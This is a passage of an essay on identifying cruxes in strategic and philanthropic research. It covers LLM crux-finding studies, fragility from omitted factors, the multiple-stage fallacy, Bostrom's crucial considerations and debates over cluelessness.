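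Among pairs of very similar cruxes that both included a number, 84% used different numbers. Very similar cruxes also had different answers 24% of the time. So a researcher who identifies the right topic may still choose a question that resolves too late, or one so strict that the answer will almost certainly be no.

The Louvre scores exaggerate the difference somewhat, though. On 21 October, learning that police would arrest and charge a suspect within a month would have been nearly as informative as learning about the arrest alone. DeepSeek's crux scored badly because most of its information came out before it resolved. Another model's crux was whether police would recover a jewel by mid-November. A yes would have settled the original question, but the crux scored almost nothing because the answer was no. For this reason, Dai and colleagues warn against treating a single score as the value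 of a crux, and rely on averages over many questions.

Even the averages understate the effect of news that arrives gradually. About 64% of the cruxes resolved as no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. By then, traders had usually had weeks to notice that nothing was happening. The same problem would affect the concerned participants' crux about dangerous AI abilities. If no such abilities appeared by 2030, the participants' views might change a good deal over the years but hardly at all on the last day. Unrelated news can also move the price on the day a crux resolves.

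### One answer or many

A model may also rely on cruxes that it doesn't mention when asked. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested this by having models make the same forecast many times. If some of the forecasts assume one thing and some assume the opposite, and the difference could have changed the conclusion, they count it as a crux. They compared three ways of finding such cruxes:

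- asking a model to name them in advance
- reading one finished forecast and extracting them
- comparing many finished forecasts, two at a time, and noting where they take different sides

The study used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts for each, and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 for each. When asked in advance about Iowa State's game against Kentucky, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive. Comparing its forecasts revealed other points, including whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

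To see how well two lists matched, Reber and colleagues took 25 cruxes from each and sorted all 50 into groups. Two cruxes belonged together if settling one would settle the other. They then calculated the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists, which was only 13.4% in basketball.

They didn't expect 100%, because many cruxes match no other and form a group of one. For a fair comparison, they kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. After shuffling, a group of one still can't contain cruxes from both lists, but a group of two does 51% of the time and a group of three 77%. The average over all the groups was 39.2%.

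The models' score of 13.4% is well below what a good list would get, but it isn't worse than guessing. A model that named irrelevant factors would score close to zero, because nothing on its list would match. The shuffled figure is roughly what a model would score if its list were as good as a random sample of the cruxes found by comparing forecasts. When Reber and colleagues split the cruxes found by comparison into two halves, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the original two lists did.

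| Measure | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap when a model names cruxes in advance | 13.4% | 39.9% |
| Same, with labels shuffled | 39.2% | 70.9% |
| Overlap when cruxes come from one forecast | 18.8% | 48.5% |
| Same, with labels shuffled | 25.1% | 44.0% |

Reading one forecast was a better way to identify cruxes than asking for them in advance. In Metaculus, the cruxes from one forecast were about as good as a random sample of the full list, so they still covered only part of it. In basketball, they matched 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing the other forecasts, versus 37.8% when the labels were shuffled.

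In basketball, the median number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. In Metaculus it levelled off near 5. The grouping method is a likelier explanation for this difference than world events having fewer cruxes than basketball games. The level of detail it uses can change each time, and in the overlap test it divided 50 cruxes into about 20 groups per game but only about 5 per event. In Metaculus, some smaller sets of forecasts even produced more groups than all twelve forecasts in the count did, although adding forecasts can't reduce the true number of distinct cruxes.

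Some of the mismatch comes from differences in how specific the cruxes were. In basketball, 91% of the cruxes found by comparison and 32% of those named in advance included a particular value, such as a number of turnovers. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the gap between the real and shuffled figures narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but the overlap stayed at about 17%.

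The more serious problem is that the scoring weighted every crux equally. Missing a star player's injury would lower a model's score no more than missing a minor statistic from March, so a model could name the three cruxes that matter most and still score badly. Some cruxes may also have come from differences between the source materials. Each basketball forecast used one of three scouting reports on each team, so two forecasts could disagree about a fact because only one of the reports mentioned it.

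The matching was also automatic. Reber and colleagues checked it against another AI model's judgments of 2,000 pairs, but that model counted only 34 as matches, and only three of those paired items from different lists. Three pairs are far too few to show how often the method misses matches between lists, which are the ones that determine the result.

Most of the models were small. GPT-5.4 nano made the basketball forecasts and named the cruxes in advance. The full GPT-5.4 named the cruxes for Metaculus, but it saw only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. For example, the full GPT-5.4 had no access to the news that a rival's bankruptcy might affect Frontier Airlines. Three other families of models had the same difficulty in basketball, so the problem isn't limited to one company's models.

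Considerably stronger models have appeared since both 2026 studies. They would probably do better on CruxBench, because its scores have closely followed general capability. It's harder to predict how well they would name their own cruxes. A stronger model should have more knowledge of what could matter, but its forecasts may also differ on subtler points.

### What carries over to strategic research

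The adversarial collaboration is the closest of the four to strategic research, because its participants were arguing about a question that strategists face. Its results support asking each side for its cruxes separately. But people with different forecasts may still recommend the same policy. One participant thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. For someone who agrees, much of the gap that the two groups discussed for eight weeks is irrelevant to what governments should do.

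Wording matters in strategic research too, because researchers have to turn broad worries into events they can watch for. The foundation's question about a pause on AI training resembles the question about charges in the Louvre case. It requires inspectors' reports as well as signatures, and by the time the inspectors report, most of the news may already be known. The foundation could watch for both events, holding back some of its grants after the signatures and the rest after the reports.

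Comparing several independent analyses is worth trying with people, although the evidence for it comes from models. A director could give three analysts the same question, have them write their recommendations without talking to each other, and look for assumptions on which they differ. Analysts with different backgrounds should disagree on more points than nine runs of the same model do. But they cost far more than model runs, and a person can't forget their first analysis and write a fresh one.

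This method, like a search of the foundation's formula, can't reveal a factor that every analyst leaves out. If all three analysts started from that formula, the other donor's plans wouldn't count as a crux by Reber and colleagues' definition, because no two analyses would differ on them.

These percentages don't apply directly to strategic research. A model's 13.4% overlap on basketball games is almost no help in estimating what share of the important cruxes a strategist will miss, and a 30-day betting question is very different from a decision whose results may take decades to appear. A more direct test would be to have several strategists list the cruxes in their own reports, then pay independent critics to look for others. The strategists would then have to say whether each new factor, if true, would change their recommendation. None of the four studies did this, so it remains unknown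 how many cruxes a careful human author leaves out.

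## Why naming only a few cruxes makes an analysis fragile

Two reports can each name two cruxes and deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose the first names the only two factors that could overturn its advice, while the second names two out of ten. A reader who checks the named cruxes and finds that they hold has good reason to accept the first report's advice, but hasn't checked eight of the factors that could overturn the second's.

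An analysis is fragile if it names only a few of the many factors that could overturn its conclusion, because someone may well add one that reverses the advice. A conclusion that few factors could overturn is sturdy, though people might say that it too has "few cruxes". Leaving cruxes out can make a weak conclusion look strong, and naming them doesn't weaken it, since those factors could have overturned it all along.

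A short list of cruxes can mean that few factors could overturn the conclusion, or that the author stopped looking early. Readers can't learn much from the list's length until they know how hard the author looked.

### How omissions inflate confidence

Suppose a new AI law will work only if five things happen: the legislature passes it, the courts uphold it, the regulator finds competent staff, the companies stay in the country, and later governments enforce it. If each has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An author who thinks only of the legislature and the courts would calculate 0.9², or 81%. Both estimates are correct, but the answer is 22 points too high. Leaving out a crux usually makes the limit set by the crux rule too high.

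An omission can also reverse a recommendation. For the foundation with $10 million, spending now is worth 1 per dollar and waiting is worth 0.84. If its grants would also draw experienced researchers away from other useful projects, and this cut the value of spending now by 20%, spending now would be worth 0.80. The foundation should then wait, even though its original analysis of waiting was correct.

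Readers tend not to lower their confidence enough to allow for factors that an analysis leaves out. Psychologists have studied this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". If someone removes a branch that accounts for 20% of failures, that 20% should move to the branch for all other causes. In *Where is the fault in fault trees?* (1994), Russo and Kolzow report that people move only part of it. One reason was that the missing causes didn't come to mind easily. An author who adds "10% for anything else" to a list of cruxes has the same difficulty, so 10% may well be too low.

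However, some omitted factors favour the conclusion. The foundation's formula also leaves out the organisations that early grants help to start, which are a reason to spend sooner. Suppose the omitted effects are equally likely to raise or lower the value of spending now by 20%. Spending now is then worth either 1.2 or 0.8 per dollar, or 1 on average, so the foundation should still spend now if it has to decide today. But there is a 50% chance that waiting, which is worth 0.84, would be better. Finding out which case is real would be worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.02 per dollar, or $200,000. Possible omissions are therefore a good reason to keep looking for missing factors, but a much weaker reason to do the opposite of what the analysis recommends.

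The same applies to the AI law if it could do good in some other way, such as by companies adopting its standards voluntarily even if a court struck it down. Authors are overconfident when they forget conditions and underconfident when they forget alternative routes. Someone promoting a plan is probably more likely to forget an obstacle than an extra way for the plan to succeed.

### When the argument is wrong

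An author can get every listed factor right and still reason badly from them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined this problem in reports that give tiny probabilities for enormous disasters. Such a report really gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

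P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

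A physicist gave a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, which is bound to be far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Strategic researchers rarely work with such small numbers, but their arguments are much more likely to be wrong. Suppose a policy has a 95% chance of success if a report's argument is sound. A reader who thinks the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and would otherwise give the policy a 50% chance, should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.815, or about 82%, confident that the policy will succeed.

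Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by dividing it into theory, model and calculations. A report on AI regulation might rely on a theory that companies respond to penalties, a model of how this law would affect particular companies, and arithmetic. If the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate, the model has an 80% chance given that theory, and the arithmetic has a 97% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 70% chance of being sound. Even the arithmetic deserves some doubt, because studies cited by Ord and colleagues found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and dose errors in about 1–2% of hospital drug administrations.

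The correction is small when a report's estimate is already close to the one the reader would make without it. It equals P(¬A) times the difference between the two estimates. For the report's estimate of 95%, that is 0.3 × 0.45, or 13.5 percentage points. An estimate of 60% would fall by only 3 points. The correction can also raise an estimate, since a report that gives a policy a 5% chance may be too pessimistic.

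Any argument may be flawed, but a second, independent argument can reduce the effect of a flaw. If another argument for the policy also has a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 9%. If one sound argument is enough to justify 95% confidence, the reader can be about 91% confident overall.

None of this depends directly on how many cruxes the author has named. A report with twenty cruxes can be based on a mistaken theory, and naming more won't correct it. A longer list mainly helps critics find the mistake, especially if it includes assumptions about how the world works as well as numbers that go into a formula.

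### One input that outweighs the rest

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell distinguishes two ways to reach a decision. In sequence thinking, people use a single model. They break the decision into questions, give their best guess for each, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they consider the decision from several perspectives and limit how much any uncertain one can count.

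Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for errors and weak organisations. In Karnofsky's example, this means halving the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it, and cutting the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and someone who imagines trillions of future people can easily produce such an estimate. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but would also consider expert opinion and the record of similar charities, which both favour vaccination.

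An argument that depends on many claims can fail because one of them is wrong. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, which means having one's body frozen in the hope of future revival. He thought each was 50–80% likely. At 80% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. If the probability of one were actually one in 100,000, that chance would fall to roughly one in 750,000. An eleventh proposition that Hanson hadn't thought of could lower it just as much.

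The foundation's formula has the same weakness, because a single uncertain forecast about investments nearly determines the answer. With tenfold growth, waiting is worth 6 per dollar, and spending now would be better only if the chance of being too late were above 90%. A cluster thinker would also ask what experienced grantmakers recommend and what has happened to other donors who postponed giving. If the grantmakers' advice and the other donors' experience both supported spending at least some money now, the foundation might do so, whether the formula put waiting at 6 or at 1.1.

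In sequence thinking, every necessary link in the argument is a crux, so leaving one off the list is dangerous. A conclusion based on several perspectives may survive the failure of any one of them, so it may actually have few cruxes or none. This only helps if the perspectives are independent. Grantmakers who all learned from the same mentor, for example, may be repeating one opinion.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for final decisions, partly because successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models. But he thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. Cluster thinkers often can't explain their conclusions, and the reasons they give when asked may not be very convincing. They may also dismiss good ideas for being strange. Karnofsky says he at first resisted the case for worrying about some global catastrophic risks because it looked like a naive chain of logic, but later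 came to regard it as extremely important.

At GiveWell, he used sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make a decision. Strategic researchers could do the same, using a formula to find possible cruxes and other perspectives to limit the formula's influence. They would still have to judge how much weight each perspective deserves, and past experience may be a poor guide to a technology with no close precedent.

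### How many cruxes does a belief have?

If most beliefs depend on a single crux, a short list of cruxes is often complete. Duncan Sabien of the Center for Applied Rationality thought such beliefs were common. In his view, most people most of the time haven't carefully weighed their evidence. One consideration matters far more to them than the others, which they have often added later as justification. Someone might give twenty reasons for a view but abandon the view at once if the important reason failed.

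Gregory Lewis thought that cruxes were rare among careful people discussing difficult topics. Their confidence usually comes from many moderately important considerations, and experts who disagree mostly differ about how much weight each one deserves. He therefore saw finding a single crux as a warning sign that a person may be giving it too much weight, and thought they should check whether experts also consider it decisive. The workshop's staff had different views on this. One wrote that a typical belief has many cruxes, and gave three for supporting a higher top tax rate: that there is too much inequality, that raising the rate would do little economic harm, and that extra government spending is valuable.

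A numerical example shows how Lewis could be right. An analyst starts with even odds that an AI law will make people safer, then finds six independent considerations in its favour. Each one doubles the odds, which brings them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If one consideration turns out to be worthless, the odds are still 32 to 1. If she recommends any law that she thinks is at least 75% likely to help, five of the six would have to be worthless before she changed her advice, so none of them is a crux.

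But suppose all six considerations depend on AI companies staying in the country. If the companies would leave, the odds return to even and the analyst can't recommend the law. That assumption is her one crux, and it isn't among the six considerations, just as in Eli Tyre's Moon example. If she seriously doubts that the companies would stay, she should also be much less than 98% confident.

In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre applies the same reasoning to technical papers with about ten supposedly separate arguments, any one of which would be enough. If each has a 30% chance of being sound and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But they might all depend on an assumption that is 60% likely to be true, with each argument having a 50% chance of being sound if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each argument would still have a 30% chance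 overall, but the chance that at least one is sound would be only 60%. Tyre recommends looking for such shared assumptions and examining them directly. He also suggests checking whether a very general summary of one's reasons is a crux before going into detail.

Sabien's and Lewis's claims conflict less than they seem to, because Sabien was mainly describing how people hold beliefs, while Lewis was describing how careful people ought to hold them. Both relied on experience and argument, and neither had counted the cruxes in a sample of strategic reports. In a written analysis, the number of cruxes also depends on how the author argues. Multiplying several uncertain factors can make each of them a crux, while adding up many small considerations may produce none. Shared assumptions can appear in either kind of argument.

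### Long lists can mislead too

While leaving out conditions makes an event look more likely than it is, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough conditions for it and hesitating to call any of them nearly certain.

| Chance of each condition | 2 conditions | 5 conditions | 10 conditions | 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
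| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Few people can reliably tell a 95% chance from a 99% chance. Confusing them for every condition changes the estimated probability that all the conditions hold by 8 percentage points when there are two conditions and by 46 when there are twenty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates the problem with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

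Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates:

- People forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages, or they underestimate how much that success would change their view. A Trump who had won the early contests was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was imagining in August.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is another route to the outcome.
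- They prefer moderate probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the result. Sceptics are also tempted to add more stages.

A low forecast in August may still have been reasonable. The Alignment Forum's entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the more likely mistake was giving Trump at most a 50% chance at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had passed the first four.

Forecasts about AI have also used long lists. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less by 2043. The probabilities ranged from 16% for sufficiently cheap computation to 95% for avoiding a severe depression, and their product was 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that any such method is "almost fated to produce low odds". The ten probabilities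 would have to average about 79% for their product to reach even 10%.

They knew about the usual mistakes and tried to avoid them. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also face a higher risk of war. It is harder to say whether they adjusted enough. If AI took over most software engineering, it might speed up work on algorithms, robots and chips, so several of their conditions could become much more likely at once. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster's median date for such automation had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automating software engineering is much less demanding than the 2043 milestone, so the earlier date doesn't refute the estimate of 0.4%, but it is a good reason to doubt that the ten conditions are so hard to meet together.

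Joe Carlsmith is more cautious about his method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplied probabilities for six premises and got about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He noted that this was a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%.

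Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak test of whether the number of premises mattered, because he had deliberately kept the versions consistent. But he usefully points out that someone who combines several conditions into one premise may forget how many things have to go right, so using fewer premises can hide the problem instead of solving it.

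The method isn't always a mistake. Yudkowsky had criticised a blogger, Jeff Kaufman, for using it to estimate the odds of cryonics working. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages. For example, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society able to create one would probably have very cheap computers. He added that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the overall share who will buy. But businesses can check their estimates against thousands of customers, and strategic researchers usually have no comparable data.

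Kaufman found one mistake in his first version, which had so many separate entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. Readers of a fault tree tend to leave too little room for missing causes, but an author who adds a little room at every step can easily leave too much. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when it was split in two, so an opponent of a policy could make one risk look larger by dividing it into several cruxes.

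Listing many alternative routes to an event can make it look too likely, as TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If a policy can fail in eight mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance, its total chance of failure is 16%. Someone who gives each a 5% chance gets 40%, although none of the eight estimates looks unreasonable.

These problems affect people who combine probabilities, but they don't justify hiding cruxes. An author can list ten conditions and give a single estimate for the whole outcome, or estimate a few groups of related conditions. In the AI law example, the last three conditions might each be 98% likely in a country that had already passed the law and upheld it in court. The chance of success would then be about 76%, closer to the short list's 81% than to 59%. The three conditions still belong on the list, because the law could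 fail if any one of them isn't met.

### Recognising an unfinished list

A short list of cruxes is easiest to justify when one fact settles the decision. If a foundation's charter requires it to spend everything this year, it doesn't need to estimate investment growth. The author should still explain why the other factors don't matter, and name the interpretation of the charter as a crux.

Authors can also show which factors they considered and rejected. A reader can then dispute a statement such as "Growth is not a crux because our advisers expect 1.2 to 1.6, and waiting wins only above 1.67." If a report lists no rejected factors, its author may have written down the first few cruxes that came to mind. The author's memory isn't a good check, since AI models failed to name many of the cruxes on which their own forecasts differed.

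If every crux an author names is an input to their formula, they probably haven't looked beyond it. A more complete search would also consider side effects, other people's reactions and options the analysis left out, and would include critics who disagree with the conclusion. If several critics work separately and find only factors the author has already considered, the list is probably close to complete, at least for people who think like those critics. More cruxes are likely to remain if each critic finds a different one. Repeated reversals in past advice on the same question also suggest that some are missing.

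A wide margin makes omissions less dangerous. If waiting were worth only 0.30 per dollar, a side effect would have to cut the value of spending now by more than 70% to change the foundation's choice. At 0.84, a cut of just over 16% is enough. The foundation's original list contains only the three inputs to its formula, and working backwards soon turned up other cruxes. Its staff should assume that the list is unfinished and ask some outside critics before they spend the whole $10 million.

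## Considerations nobody has thought of yet

Outside critics can tell the foundation about cruxes its staff overlooked, but not about an idea that hasn't occurred to anyone. Bostrom (2014) illustrates the problem in a talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, with a hiker who has a map and a compass. The hiker is deciding how much drinking water to pour away to save weight, and trying to follow the compass more exactly. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and all the careful readings are worthless.

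The loose magnet is a crucial consideration. Bostrom defines this, for someone with a fixed standard of what is good, as an idea that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level aim. Most cruxes are less dramatic. High investment growth, for instance, would change only *when* the foundation should spend its $10 million. Discovering that AI safety grants tend to speed up dangerous AI might be a crucial consideration, because the foundation would then have to ask whether to make them at all.

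Some ideas can't overturn a plan alone but might do so in combination with others. Bostrom calls these crucial consideration components. For example, learning that insects can suffer might not affect a charity's plans unless the charity also learned that one of its farming projects would harm trillions of insects.

Bostrom expects to find more crucial considerations when the goal is to do the most good for everyone, including people in the far future, than when it is to live a good life. Billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results, so we are unlikely to discover that something as basic as eating is a mistake. Nobody has that kind of experience with influencing civilisations millions of years from now. The goal of doing the most good is also hard to apply in some cases, such as an infinite universe, where it's unclear how anyone could change the total amount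 of good. Humanity may also be close enough to a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to see some of what matters but not to know what to do about it. And researchers have only recently developed some of the concepts for thinking about these questions, and are still making discoveries with them.

Even a small good deed can look doubtful from this perspective. Bostrom imagines an administrator in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time. If the list's main long-run effect is to make advanced AI arrive slightly sooner, before anyone knows how to make it safe, it might make the world worse in expectation.

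### Deliberation ladders

Sometimes one crucial consideration reverses a conclusion and another reverses it back. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. One of his examples, partly based on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is about whether to support extra funding for nanotechnology, which could let people build things with atomic precision.

| Step | New consideration | Verdict on extra funding |
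|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Support it |
| 2 | It could also lead to weapons that threaten humanity's survival. | Don't support it |
| 3 | Someone will almost certainly develop it anyway, and irresponsible developers would make it more dangerous. | Support it |
| 4 | Responsible developers are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't support it |
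| 5 | Serious preparation will begin only after a massive project starts. A project that starts earlier will take longer, which leaves more time to prepare. | Support it strongly |
| 6 | Superintelligence or widespread surveillance could remove the danger if it came first, and humanity will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway. | Oppose it |
| 7 | Opposing it would antagonise scientists, whose cooperation could achieve more than a small group's lobbying. | Don't oppose it |

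Bostrom sees no reason to think the ladder ends there. In the slides for the talk, he also gives a ten-step ladder about whether to vote in a national election, and each step after the first reverses the conclusion of the one before.

These ladders probably make reasoning look less stable than it is. Bostrom chose the steps to illustrate reversals, and he lets each new consideration outweigh all the earlier ones. An analyst could instead combine steps 4 and 5, for example, since both concern how much time there will be to prepare, and estimate once how funding affects that time rather than changing sides twice. But an analyst who had never thought of step 6 could weigh the first five correctly and still give the wrong advice.

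### A model of future reversals

A simple model shows how much undiscovered considerations could matter. Suppose n of them remain, and each has an independent probability p of reversing the verdict held when it is discovered. The final verdict will match today's if the number of reversals is even, since two reversals cancel out.

Let F be the probability that the verdict still agrees with today's after some of the considerations. After one more, this probability is

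F(1 − p) + (1 − F)p

The first term covers agreement that continues, and the second covers disagreement that another reversal corrects. Each step multiplies the difference between F and ½ by 1 − 2p. Since F starts at 1, the probability that today's verdict is the final one is

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

| Chance that each consideration reverses the verdict | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
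| 5% | 95% | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 61% | 54% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If each undiscovered consideration has a 20% chance of reversing the conclusion, five of them are enough to make today's conclusion little better than a coin toss. But as long as that chance is below 50%, today's conclusion never becomes less likely than its opposite, so there is still no reason to switch.

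The model is an illustration, since nobody knows n or p, and some of its assumptions are too pessimistic. Later considerations may be weaker than earlier ones. If the chance of a reversal starts at 20% and halves each time, today's verdict has a 70% chance of being the verdict after five considerations, rather than 54%, and the chance stays close to 70% no matter how many more follow.

The model assumes that a new consideration has no effect unless it reverses the verdict, but in practice it may also strengthen the verdict and make later reversals harder. Suppose one option leads by 2 points, and each new consideration is equally likely to add or remove 1 point. Three considerations can reverse the verdict only if all three count against the leading option, which has a 12.5% chance. If the first one supports that option, its lead grows to 3 points and the next two can't reverse the verdict.

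Examples of past reversals can easily lead to too high an estimate of p. Bostrom counts an idea as a crucial consideration only if it overturns something, so a list of famous ones leaves out every idea that confirmed an existing plan.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, offers a way to limit the chance of a reversal without counting the remaining considerations. He assumes that people can't predict which way further thought will move their estimates, because if they could, they should already have moved them. Let v be the preferred option's current lead, and R the total of the squared changes that they expect further thought to make to it. Then

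P(reversal) ≤ R / (R + v²)

In the example with a lead of 2 points and three considerations, R is 3, so the limit is 3/7, or about 43%. This is higher than the true chance of 12.5% because the limit has to hold for every possible pattern of changes with the same R. If the lead were 10 points, the limit would be about 3%.

R is hard to estimate. West suggests using the size of past changes, and argues that people usually think first of the considerations that matter most to them. For example, someone choosing between two AI safety projects will ask how quickly each could be finished long before asking which one their friend Bob thinks is cooler. Bob's opinion might turn out to matter most if he later became an influential politician, but the person choosing could not have known that at the time.

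West compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which searches longer when its choice of move keeps changing. In his example, the choice changes in the 16th round of search, changes back in the 18th, and stays the same for two more rounds before the program moves. A commenter objected that chess programs learn from huge numbers of games, while the future may be unlike anything people have experienced. West agreed that this is a reason to be sceptical of estimates of R, although the formula would still hold.

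He also acknowledges that his limit covers only what people could work out from facts they already have, and that the limit may not be small. If major surprises keep arriving, R will stay large. It seems plausible that one person working for an afternoon thinks of the biggest considerations first, but less plausible that a field does so over several decades, because researchers can't rank an idea that depends on concepts nobody has invented.

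### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni draws a much more radical conclusion. By "unawareness" he means both that some possible outcomes have never occurred to us and that we imagine others too vaguely to judge how good they would be. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers an enormous range of futures. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises:

1. **Normative.** Preferring one action to another for the sake of everyone affected takes more than a feeling or a rule of thumb. We must have reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
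2. **Conceptual.** If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason. The two actions are then incomparable, and we shouldn't force ourselves to make a best guess.
3. **Empirical.** Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions really is that vague.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on these impartial grounds. We may still have other reasons for a choice, such as honesty or compassion.

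Suppose a grant would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. Suppose also that a future under human control is worth between 20 and 100, and one under AI control between 0 and 50, though these numbers are invented. The grant is then worth between 0.01 × (20 − 50) = −0.3 and 0.01 × (100 − 0) = 1. DiGiovanni objects to averaging over this range because, he argues, any choice of weights would be arbitrary. In his view, the grant is better than doing nothing only if it is better under every reasonable set of estimates.

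Options can be incomparable without being equal. If the grant and doing nothing were exactly equal, a bonus of 0.1 would make the grant better. Here, the bonus only shifts the range to between −0.2 and 1.1, so the options remain incomparable.

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise partly by pointing to how little anyone knows about superintelligence or civilisations spread across space. He also argues that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that changed whether something seemed good or bad, so they should expect to discover more. They also can't assume that the considerations they have found are representative, because people may be more likely to notice interesting ones.

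### Replies to each premise

Many of the published replies come from EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event in August with an essay competition. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, won first prize with an argument against both the normative premise and the step from the premises to the conclusion. Suppose you have no idea how likely some claim is, so that anything from below 1% to above 99% seems reasonable. You have three options:

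- save 100 lives if the claim is true
- save 100 lives if the claim is false
- save one life for certain

DiGiovanni's standard doesn't let you prefer either bet to saving one life for certain, because each bet would save less than one life on average under some reasonable probability. But whatever the probability is, at least one of the bets is far better than the certain option. Thornley finds it implausible that choosing the certain option could be justified.

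Flipping a fair coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives on average, whatever the claim's probability, so it beats the certain option even by DiGiovanni's standard. More generally, under standard mathematical assumptions, if an option isn't the best under any reasonable set of estimates, some random mixture of other options beats it under all of them. If such options exist in real life, DiGiovanni's conclusion is false as stated.

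Real examples of these options are harder to identify. Thornley suggested giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, because it's hard to see how further thought could show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. When a commenter pointed out that $5 might be exactly as good as the other two amounts, Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. The argument may still rule out some poor choices, but the foundation probably can't use it to decide whether to spend or wait, since each could be best under some reasonable estimates.

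Critics of the conceptual premise ask why vague evidence should stop us from making best guesses. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill reply that we can treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, which doesn't keep us from weighing possibilities. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least describe the outcomes we are weighing. Someone who adds a catch-all outcome for "anything else" has no good basis for choosing its value.

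Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposes degrees of preference. Under DiGiovanni's rule, a clear preference disappears as soon as a single reasonable set of estimates disagrees. One of Vinding's formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. For the grant, which is worth between −0.3 and 1, compared with doing nothing, which is worth 0, the result is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. This is more informative than "incomparable", but it depends on where the range ends. The result would be 1 if the grant's worst case were 0, and 0 if it were −1. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, doubts that anyone can locate the ends precisely enough.

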